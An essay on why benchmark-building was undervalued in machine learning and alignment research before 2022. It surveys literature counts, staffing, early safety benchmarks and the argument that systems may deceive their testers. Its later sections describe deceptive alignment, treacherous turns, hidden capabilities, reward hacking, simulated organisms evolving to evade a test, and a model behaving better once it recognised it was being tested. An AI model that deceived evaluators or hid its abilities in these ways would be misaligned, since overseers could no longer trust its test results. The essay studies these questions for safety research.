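Sociologists use the term "invisible work" for labour that people rely on without noticing, often until it goes wrong. Checking a benchmark is an example. In a published paper, a dataset with correct answers looks just like one in which a fifth of them are wrong, and a reviewer would have to redo the checks to tell the difference. The people who label the data are even less visible. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. *Datasets* classes their labour as "ghost work", a term from a book by Mary Gray and Siddharth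 Suri. But the obscurity of these workers is poor evidence about the people who design benchmarks, such as Fei-Fei Li, who became famous for ImageNet.

Many benchmark users had little reason to demand more careful work. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score 80%, and a model that is right nine times in ten will score about 72% if it does not share the key's mistakes. The better model still scores higher, which is enough for someone comparing two methods, but the errors mislead anyone who wants to know how often a model is right.

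Tedium doesn't fully explain the low status of building benchmarks, because work on methods is tedious too. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2018 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of a series of published improvements in language modelling, which researchers had credited to ingenious network designs. Melis and his colleagues found that the gains came from better tuning of the settings, and that with equal tuning a network type hardly modified since 1997 did best. Tuning is tedious, but it gave researchers a higher score that they could present as the result of a clever idea, which correcting a benchmark's answer key does not.

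Barnes's own organisation specialises in careful testing, so she has an interest in the view that academics are careless. She also thought that people outside academia find it easier to get funding to pay large numbers of workers. If so, some academics skipped the checks because they could not afford them. Filan wondered whether people worried about existential risk build better tests because they are "ideologues" with particular things they want to find out. Barnes was unsure, and said such people were definitely not the only ones doing good science.

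### The charge that prizes favoured theory

Some critics of machine learning conferences say that award committees favoured theory and that reviewers preferred complicated methods to simple ones that worked. Both preferences would put benchmarks at a disadvantage, because benchmarks are usually neither theoretical nor complicated.

There is some evidence of such a taste. Lipton and Steinhardt point to the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the algorithm was meant for, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Steinhardt also admits that a passage on "staged strong Doeblin chains" in his own 2015 paper had little to do with the proposed algorithm but might have made the paper seem deeper.

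Best-paper awards only partly support the critics. Two of the three best papers at NeurIPS in 2020 were theoretical. The third was the GPT-3 paper, and much of it reports the model's scores on more than two dozen existing datasets. Two of the six outstanding papers at NeurIPS in 2021 were about evaluation. One showed how researchers mislead themselves when they compare reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, on only a few runs. The other proposed a measure of how much machine-written text differs from human writing. ACL's best paper of 2020 presented a method of testing language models for specific failures, such as mishandling negation.

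Theory may still have won more than its share. To find out, one would need to know how many theoretical papers authors submitted. But the committees plainly did not think that work on evaluation was beneath a prize. None of these winners was mainly a new set of test questions, though. The evaluation papers offered better ways of measuring, complete with statistics or software, and so they looked more like the method papers that reviewers were used to. (NeurIPS gave separate awards for its new datasets track.)

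A preference for theory also doesn't explain why benchmarks ranked below methods, because most machine learning research was empirical and such a preference would have hurt ordinary method papers too. A preference for complicated methods is a better explanation, but it is hard to separate from reviewers' demand for novelty.

### Research on what benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park has poor construct validity, because people could pass it without being able to handle traffic.

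Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning found a similar problem in 2016 with a popular test of reading comprehension, in which a program answers questions about news stories. As Lipton and Steinhardt report, a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence of the story. Only 2% required more than one sentence, and the other 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. A program that could not connect two sentences might therefore have scored 73%. Simple programs beat the elaborate ones researchers had previously tried on the test. A high score was evidence that a program could find the right sentence, which is much less than most people mean by comprehension.

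Raji and colleagues made a broader objection in 2021. They compared benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly holds "everything in the whole wide world". Researchers treated ImageNet as a measure of general visual understanding and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argued that any benchmark is "inherently specific, finite and contextual", so none could support claims that broad. Better questions might fix the fault that Chen and her colleagues had found, but if Raji and colleagues were right, researchers would also have to give up the broad claims.

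A paper showing that a popular test is weak has few natural supporters. Everyone who has published a good score on the test loses something, including many of the people qualified to review the paper. Those who gain are mostly future users of AI systems, who do not review for conferences. Such a paper also has no algorithm or record score to present. Lipton and Steinhardt urged machine learning conferences to make room for critical writing, because algorithms and experiments are not enough to settle whether a problem is worth working on. They acknowledged a conflict of interest, since they were writing criticism themselves.

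That account of the incentives is plausible, but there is little evidence that critics suffered for their criticism. Chen and her colleagues published at ACL. Dataset critics also had audiences. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) thanks listeners at Carnegie Mellon University, Google and Apple for their comments. It also thanks Emily Bender, one of Raji's co-authors, so some critics were evidently in touch with each other. Complaints about benchmarks were common enough for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay to call them "a good tradition" among researchers.

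The same essay grants that the critics were right but gives a reason the field could carry on anyway. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it in everything but size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If nearly any large set of pictures ranks methods correctly, someone choosing between methods can ignore whether ImageNet measures visual understanding. The result is about image classification, and the essay warns that rankings are less stable on the multi-task benchmarks used for language models. It also came after the period in question, so researchers who ignored construct validity before 2022 were relying on luck or instinct.

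### Which causes mattered most

A comparison with NLP conferences points to reviewing criteria as the most likely reason benchmark papers were so scarce at NeurIPS. Researchers in both places faced the same tedious checking and anonymous review, and NLP had the stronger tradition of agency-run tests. But by 2021 NLP conferences had a recognised category in which a dataset could count as a contribution, while NeurIPS had only just created one. The comparison is loose, since nobody has measured how NLP reviewers treated dataset papers.

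If Barnes is right that researchers in 2024 could still get much of the credit for a careless dataset, new criteria did not make careful work professionally worthwhile. The better explanation here seems to be that checking is invisible to reviewers. A conference can create a benchmark track in a year, but its reviewers still cannot tell how many answers are wrong without repeating the checks themselves.

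Taste and the fear of offending colleagues probably mattered less. The prize lists are evidence against taste as an explanation, and the evidence for fear of offending colleagues is mostly reasoning about incentives. The agency tests matter mainly because they led researchers to use benchmarks to find out whose method was better. A rough test was often good enough for that, so the field had some reason to reward better methods more than better tests. But anyone who wanted to know what a system could do needed a valid test with correct answers, and researchers got the least credit for providing those.

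## What did alignment researchers work on before 2022?

Few alignment researchers specialised in testing models, although they depended little on conference reviewers and could have done so whatever NeurIPS reviewers thought of such work. Bibliographies and staff lists compiled between 2020 and 2022 show a mix of theory and experiments rather than a general preference for theory and interpretability. Theory made up about half of the articles in the largest collection, while most of the people on a 2022 staff list belonged to groups that mainly or partly ran experiments.

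### How bibliographers sorted the literature

The largest count comes from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects, and an algorithm sorted the lists into five clusters. They then chose a name for each cluster by looking at who had written the most in it.

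| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% |
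| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% |

Kirchner and colleagues describe the work on foundations, values and governance as theoretical. Together these clusters contain 64% of the articles, or 52% without governance. These shares are approximate because the clusters add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 they list for their two sources.

The field probably put even less than 52% of its effort into theory. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum, and a forum post usually takes less work than a paper. A few people also wrote much of it. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the articles on foundations, and the five most prolific authors wrote up to 45% of them, depending on how many they co-wrote.

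The collection was also missing many recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues had extended a list from 2020 by hand, and the number of preprints in the collection fell sharply after 2019. They then trained a program to find papers they had missed. With those papers counted, the number of preprints had grown as fast as the number of forum posts. Applied work tended to appear as preprints, so the table probably understates it.

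Neither measurement nor interpretability has its own cluster, since five clusters are too few to separate out small subjects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) places interpretability in the tool alignment cluster, alongside work on language models and on supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check. If that is right, interpretability was only part of a cluster that made up 19% of the literature. The two most prolific authors in that cluster were Steinhardt, with 20 articles, and Dan Hendrycks, with 17. Both helped build benchmarks, so the cluster may well include some work on measurement too.

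*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) sorted research by hand into two categories. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. "Technical safety" covers the design and understanding of such systems, and "meta safety" covers subjects such as forecasting and governance. The core list has about 360 items that 17 organisations produced between 2016 and 2020. It includes 73 technical papers for 2019 and 50 for 2020, a fall that Riedel and Deibel could not explain. Their examples of technical safety include agent foundations, robustness and decision theory, but not measurement. They also considered adding finer categories later for philosophy, governance, transparency and alignment, but not for measurement.

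Riedel and Deibel may have had no measurement category partly because of their rules for including papers. They left out any paper that researchers would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI, and any paper that was only about capabilities. Both rules could easily exclude a benchmark of general ability, however useful alignment researchers found it.

A forum author who writes as Larks also reviewed each year's research for donors from 2016 to 2021. According to *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response by another forum author, Larks evaluated a large fraction of the field's output for 2020. The 21 labels Larks used for the papers of 2021 included "AgentFoundations", "Interpretability" and "Fiction", but none was for measurement, benchmarks or evaluation.

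Larks admitted that the labels were unscientific, and papers that measured something appeared under several of them. Larks put a test of truthfulness under "Other", an extrapolation of language models' scores under "Forecasting", and a competition to build agents that could work out what people wanted in the video game Minecraft under "ValueLearning". Alignment researchers were doing some measurement in 2021, but a donor who wanted to fund it would have had trouble finding it in the review.

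### The main research programmes

MIRI's best-known programme was agent foundations. Its researchers tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, especially when the reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. In 2021, for example, Scott Garrabrant published a method for inferring the order of events from the ways a set of possibilities breaks down into separate factors. MIRI kept much of its other work private. In December 2020 it announced that research directions it had begun in 2017 had proved disappointing, and most of its engineers left.

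Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two of a system's outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method fails when people can't tell which output is better, so the same laboratories looked for ways to help people judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then both at OpenAI, tested debate and found a serious problem. A dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that the honest debater could not show the judge where the mistake was.

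Chris Olah led the work on "circuits", first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. His group tried to find out what individual neurons in a network compute and how small groups of them work together. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata, Olah and colleagues explained in plain English how part of an image classifier detects curves. They then rebuilt that part by hand from their explanation, and the copy behaved roughly the same way.

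Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. ARC's first major problem was "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose one model predicts events and a second model answers people's questions about them. In training, the second model can score just as well by giving answers people would believe as by giving answers supported by the first model's information. ARC wanted a method that reliably produces answers supported by the first model's information.

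Some researchers in these programmes took measurements. Those who worked on human feedback, for instance, counted how often people preferred one output to another. But they mostly did this to test whether a training method worked, and the counts are weak evidence of what the most capable systems of the day could do.

### How many people did each kind of research

Articles are a poor guide to how many people worked on each subject. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) estimated how many people worked on most of 24 approaches. It also placed twelve groups on a scale from conceptual work (thinking about how to align powerful AI) to applied work (experimenting with AI systems). Nine of these groups had started by the end of 2021.

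| Type of research | Groups, with estimated staff in 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conceptual | MIRI 11, ARC 3, John Wentworth's project 2 | 16 |
| Mixed | DeepMind 20–25, Center for Human-Compatible AI 20 | 40–45 |
| Mostly applied | Anthropic 35, OpenAI 30, Redwood Research 12–15, Ought 10 | 87–90 |

By these figures, about 11% of the staff worked in mostly conceptual groups. Larsen and Lifland did not put the Center on Long-Term Risk, which did game theory, or Steven Byrnes's project on brain-like AI on the scale. Including both raises the share to about 17%. Theorists evidently wrote much of the literature even though they were a small part of the paid workforce.

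The estimates are rough. Larsen and Lifland put question marks beside the numbers for Anthropic and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and said they knew little about most academic labs. They also left out many independent researchers, some of whom did theory.

More importantly, the figures are for 2022, and the field had just changed. Anthropic, Redwood and ARC all started in 2021. Without them, the totals are 13 people in conceptual groups, 40 to 45 in mixed groups and 40 in applied groups. Theory probably had a larger share a few years earlier, though nobody seems to have counted staff then. Kirchner and colleagues found that the field began with research on foundations. In a comment on *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, the first of Larks's reviews, a grateful reader described it as an overview of papers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research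 centre at Oxford.

Theory also makes up a larger share of the field when measured by spending than by headcount. By Larks's figures, MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI spent $1.65 million. But MIRI was still paying engineers for its private projects that year, so not all of its spending went to theory.

The evidence that researchers preferred interpretability comes from even fewer years and organisations. Larsen and Lifland mention interpretability in their summaries of Anthropic, Redwood and Conjecture, all founded in 2021 or later. Olah's group had studied circuits at OpenAI before then, but OpenAI's main alignment programme was learning from human feedback. Describing alignment researchers before 2022 as choosing between theory and interpretability leaves out the work of many at OpenAI and DeepMind.

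Three of the 24 summaries mention evaluation. They cover ARC, where Barnes was building a dataset to test how close models were to being able to seize power, a project that began in 2022; Sam Bowman's academic lab at New York University; and Truthful AI, a project on getting models to avoid falsehoods. Larsen and Lifland summed up Steinhardt's approach as "conceptual alignment", although he had called himself obsessed with measurement a year earlier. A count based on such summaries will miss some people who did measurement alongside other work.

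### Four tests by safety researchers

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* in November 2017. It presents a set of simple games, played on a grid of squares, that illustrate eight safety problems. In some, an agent might avoid being switched off or do needless damage on its way to a goal. The agent learns from a visible reward for completing its task, while the testers keep a hidden score that also accounts for whether it behaved safely. In one game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, so it earns more by taking it when the supervisor is away. The hidden score deducts points for the shortcut in both cases.

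Leike and his colleagues tried two of the leading learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. They acknowledged that some of the games might seem unfair, because an agent has no way of knowing about a score it never sees, but a real system is in the same position when its designer leaves something important out of its reward. They clearly saw the project as safety research, but it tested whether agents behaved well, and the games were far too simple to show whether an agent could do anything dangerous.

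Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, released the ETHICS benchmark with Steinhardt and others in August 2020. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. In one task, a model reads a short account of what someone did and predicts whether people would consider it clearly wrong. The language models of 2020 could predict many of these judgements but did worse on a harder set of questions.

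The title of the ETHICS paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, presents it as alignment work. A model with a high score on ETHICS can predict what people think is wrong, but it might still do wrong things. Hendrycks and others took a step towards testing conduct in 2021 with *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which labelled how moral each possible action was in a series of text-based adventure games. They found that many of the games rewarded immoral behaviour.

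Many of the same researchers released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) a month after ETHICS. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects and, according to *Understanding benchmarks and motivating evaluations*, come from real academic and professional tests. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored about 44%, while Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90%. GPT-3 did little better than chance on some socially important subjects, such as law and morality, and its confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

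Of the four tests, MMLU is the closest to capability measurement in the ordinary sense and the hardest to count as alignment work. Some of its makers cared about catastrophic risk, but researchers with no interest in that risk could have built the same test, which would be a reason to exclude it under Riedel and Deibel's rules. Whether MMLU counts as evidence that alignment researchers measured capabilities therefore depends on whether one classifies research by who did it or by its subject.

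Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in September 2021. It has 817 questions on 38 topics, many of them about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Human judges decided whether each answer was true. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type, apparently because they were better at imitating the false things people write.

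Lin and her colleagues picked many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. Duan (2022), in *Race to the Top*, pointed out that this puts later models descended from GPT-3 at an unfair disadvantage compared with other developers' models. Choosing questions this way also makes the 58% hard to interpret as a general rate of truthfulness, since the questions are harder for GPT-3 than randomly selected ones would be.

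Alignment researchers treated TruthfulQA as part of their field, though not a central part. Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hilton worked at OpenAI. Larks filed TruthfulQA under "Other". Larsen and Lifland listed the wider Truthful AI project as an approach to alignment. They added that, according to one of its leaders, the project was meant to help society handle difficult challenges in general, including alignment, and was not trying to solve the hard part of the alignment problem.

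Another benchmark from 2021 came closer to measuring what models could do in practice. Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant, released RAFT with collaborators to measure how far models were from automating useful work. A model sees a few examples from a real sorting task, such as classifying the ethics statements in NeurIPS papers, and then has to classify the remaining items. Larks labelled both RAFT and OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex "Capabilities". That label gave donors to safety research no obvious reason to support the work. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised a related doubt about safety benchmarks by testing whether scores on them simply rise with general ability.

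### Rarity and prestige

In December 2022, Duan wrote in *Race to the Top* that benchmarks were everywhere in most of machine learning but "still rare in the subfield of AI safety". She gave no count and was arguing for building more of them. She thought safety researchers might have underrated benchmarks compared with theory or working directly on problems. A reader of the forum version asked her to define a benchmark and remarked that the forum had no definition. The reader doubted that they were in the intended audience, so the question is only slight evidence that the idea was unfamiliar.

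Alignment researchers produced few benchmarks, but they also produced few papers of any kind. Riedel and Deibel's core list has 73 technical papers from 2019, so a single new benchmark that year would have been more than 1% of the total. The NeurIPS organisers estimated that fewer than one in 280 papers at that year's conference mainly proposed a new dataset. The comparison is crude, because NeurIPS researchers could borrow from a large stock of existing benchmarks and alignment researchers could not. Still, the small number of safety benchmarks does not by itself show that alignment researchers valued benchmarks less than other researchers did.

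There is more evidence that people admired measurement less than theory and interpretability. Larks called both Garrabrant's paper on inferring the order of events and *Curve Circuits* excellent, but had no such praise for TruthfulQA. Larsen, who wrote most of the 2022 survey, described MIRI's agent foundations as "wonderful work", though he doubted it would be useful in time. He also thought eliciting latent knowledge was one of the most promising approaches. He called Olah a legend of interpretability, but expected Olah's methods to fail on much larger models. He wrote that he did not understand Bowman's research on evaluation datasets well enough to comment.

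These are the preferences of two people, and Larsen was writing after the period ended. His co-author, Lifland, disagreed with him in places. Lifland was "very excited" about Barnes's plan to test whether models could seize power, because people had speculated a lot about how close models were to being able to do so but had done very little empirical work. He also thought that striking examples might persuade machine learning researchers to take the risk seriously. Larsen saw some value in the tests too, but thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would improve too suddenly for them to help.

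## Why did many alignment researchers put theory and interpretability before testing?

Alignment researchers had their own reasons for preferring theory or interpretability to testing. Two appeared in print well before 2022. One was that a system might strategically deceive its testers by behaving well because it expected to gain from doing so. The other was that the models available for testing might be too weak to teach researchers much. By March 2021, people in the field were also debating whether work on existing models would speed up AI. Researchers may also have expected others to build the tests anyway, or followed their own tastes, but these explanations come mostly from 2022 or later and have less evidence behind them.

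### Systems that behave well under test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case against relying on tests in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who doubted his fears about advanced AI suggested that developers could keep the AI in a sealed environment, or "box", test it there many times, and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom replied that an AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it outside the box than inside, that people will let it out only if it seems friendly, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will work this out. If all three claims are true, friendly and unfriendly AIs will act alike in the box, and testers will not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour there. In the central passage, Bostrom calls behaving nicely "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2021, *Treacherous turns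 in the wild*).

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an unfriendly AI stops cooperating because people can no longer stop it. He also thought that experience with weaker systems could mislead people. A delivery robot bumps into fewer pedestrians as it gets smarter, for example, so people might see for years that smarter machines were safer. That trend could continue until a machine became smart enough to deceive them.

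*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explained how ordinary training might produce such a system. Training changes a model until it scores well on an objective chosen by its developers, but the model might end up pursuing a different one. In the paper's example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a nine-square grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the developers will correct it only after each of the first two runs. If the robot goes to B on the first run, they will retrain it to pursue A, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, they will see nothing to correct, and it can go to B in the three remaining runs. A robot that knew this would pretend to pursue A until training ended, which the paper called "deceptive alignment".

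Hubinger and colleagues thought deceptive alignment required three things. The system must care about what happens after developers next adjust it. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of correction to end. A robot that cared only about the current run would head for B at once, and an ordinary test would expose it. They treated whether these conditions were possible and whether they were likely as separate questions, and said it was unclear when training would encourage such long-term goals.

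How much a test tells us about deception depends on how much more often honest systems pass it than deceptive ones. Suppose testers think there is a probability d that a system is deceptive. If deceptive systems pass the test with probability p, and honest systems with probability h, then the probability that a system is deceptive after it passes is

dp / (dp + (1 − d)h)

Suppose d is 20% and honest systems pass 95% of the time. If deceptive systems also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability of deception at 20%. If deceptive systems pass only 60% of the time, a pass lowers it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76), or about 14%. Passing even that test offers little reassurance, but the test would be a good alarm. Deceptive systems would fail it eight times as often as honest ones, so a system that failed would have a 67% chance of being deceptive. These numbers are invented, and nobody in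 2014 or 2019 could have estimated the real ones.

Repeating the test helps only if deceptive systems sometimes slip up. Suppose half of them recognise every test and pass as often as honest systems do, while a long series of tests catches all the others. A system that passes the whole series still has an 11% chance of being deceptive, and more tests of the same kind won't lower that chance.

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, asked whether any amount of good behaviour by an AI would satisfy Bostrom, and found no obvious answer in Bostrom's book. He compared Bostrom with philosophers of religion who deny that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against God, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Similarly, an AI that seems benevolent may be following a long-term plan that we can't understand. Danaher thought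 this reasoning could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people a further reason to share his fears.

Good behaviour in tests is still some evidence that a system is safe unless every deceptive system is a perfect mimic, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many are. A LessWrong reader made this point against Danaher, observing that the chance of perfect mimicry limits how confident tests can make us. Others on the forum doubted that mimicry would be easy, because a system that had only just become smart enough to think of deceiving its makers might be bad at it, and testers could mislead it about when they were watching.

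### Tests of what a system can do

Bostrom's argument applies mainly to tests of alignment, which measure what a system is inclined to do, and much less to tests of capability. If a model breaks into a mock company network, it can break into networks of that kind, whatever its motives were. A failure is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability, be hiding it, or have received poor instructions from the testers.

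Bostrom did suggest, in a remark Danaher quotes, that an unfriendly AI may realise it is "better off concealing some of its capability gains". But to do this, the system has to recognise the test, work out which result would suit it, and fail convincingly. A tester could look for these abilities in weaker systems, before any system was good enough at them to hide them. The argument from deception was therefore a good reason to distrust friendly behaviour in a very advanced system, but a much weaker reason not to test what the models of 2018 or 2021 could do.

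One old experiment counts against this reassurance, because it involved hidden ability in things that could not plan. As Muehlhauser recounts, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from copying any faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that he gave the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying.

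Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those outside. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Muehlhauser cited the episode, then about twenty years old, in reply to people who had told him that treacherous turns were unrealistic. It partly supports Bostrom, since a test that deletes fast copiers will favour any that look slow during the test. However, Ofria noticed the problem by measuring something outside the test and solved it with a better measurement.

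### Studying failures in weaker systems

In late 2021, while promoting his call for proposals on measuring risks, Steinhardt replied to people who had objected that the worst risks could not be measured until they arrived. For example, a misaligned system might do what people wanted until it had the resources to avoid being switched off.

Steinhardt thought that researchers could create similar failures in weaker systems and study them. One of his examples was reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit flaws in the way people score it. A future system might do this by fooling expert supervisors, which no model could do at the time. But researchers could have hurried crowd workers do the scoring instead and see whether an existing model learned to fool them. He also answered the worry that a reassuring trend might suddenly break. In one recent study, networks had abruptly begun to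 generalise correctly after long training, and in another, agents had abruptly begun to exploit their reward. Researchers could therefore use measurement to discover that a trend was unreliable, as well as to extend it.

Steinhardt gave two examples from outside AI. By December 2005, well before the 2008 financial crisis, borrowers with risky American mortgages only six months old were missing payments at an unusually high rate. In 2016, most polls showed a close presidential election, while most pundits gave Donald Trump little chance. Measurement had not prevented either surprise, but he thought people who used it had done better than people who didn't.

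His examples don't fully answer Bostrom's objection. Missed mortgage payments show up in the figures whether or not anyone is looking for them, whereas a deceptive system would try to hide its faults. A model that fools crowd workers today would be useful evidence of what supervision can miss, but a model's failure to fool them would be only weak evidence about a future system that could detect when people were testing it.

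Steinhardt also wanted such experiments because most machine learning researchers found treacherous turns speculative. He thought they were wrong to dismiss the idea confidently, but he doubted that more conceptual arguments would change many minds. He thought concrete examples that became more common as models grew would be far more convincing. If so, the people most worried about deception had much to gain from measuring its early forms.

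### Looking inside the model

Some alignment researchers instead concluded from the argument about deception that if a system's behaviour cannot show whether it is honest, its internal computations might. The clearest evidence that this was a reason for preferring interpretability comes from a discussion in early March 2021. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had circulated a draft of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which proposed work on existing language models, and Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on it.

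Yudkowsky complained that nobody had any idea what GPT-3 was thinking. He thought knowing something about a system's internal reasoning might give people "a couple of warning lights" before a treacherous turn. He said he asked Olah every year or two whether Olah's work on circuits had all the money it could use, and he wished Open Philanthropy could spend a billion dollars on such research. Hubinger called making language models transparent the most valuable research direction within standard machine learning.

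Neither Yudkowsky nor Hubinger thought interpretability was immune to deception. Yudkowsky expected the tools to stop giving warnings once a system could hide its thoughts from them, though he thought this would take more ability than fooling people through its behaviour. Hubinger said that if a model was actively trying to trick the tools, "we've already lost". He hoped instead to monitor training and design it so that it never produced a deceptive model. Cotra suspected that tools modelled on neuroscience would fail when a model used concepts that people did not understand.

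The same exchange suggests that even Cotra, a well-connected funder, misjudged MIRI's reasons in 2021, so explanations that outsiders give years later deserve even more caution. In her draft, she wrote that most MIRI researchers probably considered work like hers very unpromising or even harmful, and that she suspected a strong version of the argument from deception was part of the explanation. Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't fair, and the published version describes his view of such work as "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of other work outside MIRI.

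Recent models have shown that the worry about tests was sound. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, then subtracted it while the model was running. With the pattern partly suppressed, the rate was about 8%.

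The true rate may not be 8%, because subtracting a pattern may change other things about the model. The DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Recognising a test also doesn't prove strategic deception, since a model can behave better when it notices a test without having any long-term plan. But a result of 0% could clearly no longer be taken at face value. The problem affects other models too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. The benchmark measures how reliably each model does so and how easily models can spot particular tests.

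Bostrom and Hubinger can fairly claim to have foreseen this. But the case also supports their critics, because researchers discovered the problem by testing a model and then used an interpretability tool to improve the test. If they had put one kind of research before the other, they would have been less likely either to find the problem or to improve the test.

### Models too weak to teach much

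Alignment researchers who chose their subjects in 2014 or 2017 had little to test. The systems of the time could beat people at board games, where the rules determine who wins, but they were poor at tasks such as giving advice or summarising an article, where people have to judge the quality of the result. Testing whether these systems could manipulate their supervisors would have been pointless, because they clearly couldn't. Cotra wrote that before about 2019 researchers had no access to models that could outperform people at tasks like advising or summarising, and that alignment research agendas had largely taken shape by then. She thought many researchers simply hadn't considered working with such models.

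By 2021 Cotra thought the excuse no longer held. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone described their symptoms, it would continue the text as a random internet user might, instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. She saw this as a small version of the main problem in alignment, which is supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

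Her most concrete suggestion was "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. In one version, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions. The researchers then look for a way for people who can't program to train the model to do equally well. They might break the problem into smaller pieces or have other models explain technical terms. The experts take no part in this procedure, so their results can serve as an answer key. Cotra suggested similar projects in which people who speak only one language train a translator, or people who know no physics train a model to answer questions about it.

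Cotra was proposing to align existing models rather than measure their capabilities, and she would not have counted a benchmark of hacking skill as a central example of such work. But her projects required measurement, because researchers would need evidence that a model had an ability people weren't getting out of it, and a way to check whether a new procedure had closed that gap. The nearest existing project was a 2020 OpenAI study, led by Christiano, that used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own.

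She compared this approach with existing research. Theory was often "foggy", and funders and colleagues had trouble telling whether a paper made progress. Lessons from small artificial games might not apply to large models. Mainstream work on interpretability and reliability used larger models but paid no special attention to cases in which the model knew more than its supervisor. Her proposal would at least give people practice at something close to what they eventually wanted to do well, and software engineers could probably retrain for it in six to twelve months.

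She was very uncertain whether her projects would help with treacherous turns, and called it a weakness that she had not designed them to find deception. But she pointed out that most other research didn't address deception directly either. She also expected weaker models to show "mini-treachery" before stronger ones showed full-blown treachery, and thought researchers experienced with large models would be well placed to study it.

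Opinions differed mostly according to the kind of work people already did. Cotra said that alignment researchers who worked mainly with large neural networks were the most enthusiastic about such projects, and that many thought this was the best use of their own time. Christiano thought such work was among the best that many people could do, but that his own time was better spent on theory. Cotra had the rough impression that other theorists were less excited than he was. She was speaking only for herself, and Open Philanthropy was not inviting applications for grants of this kind.

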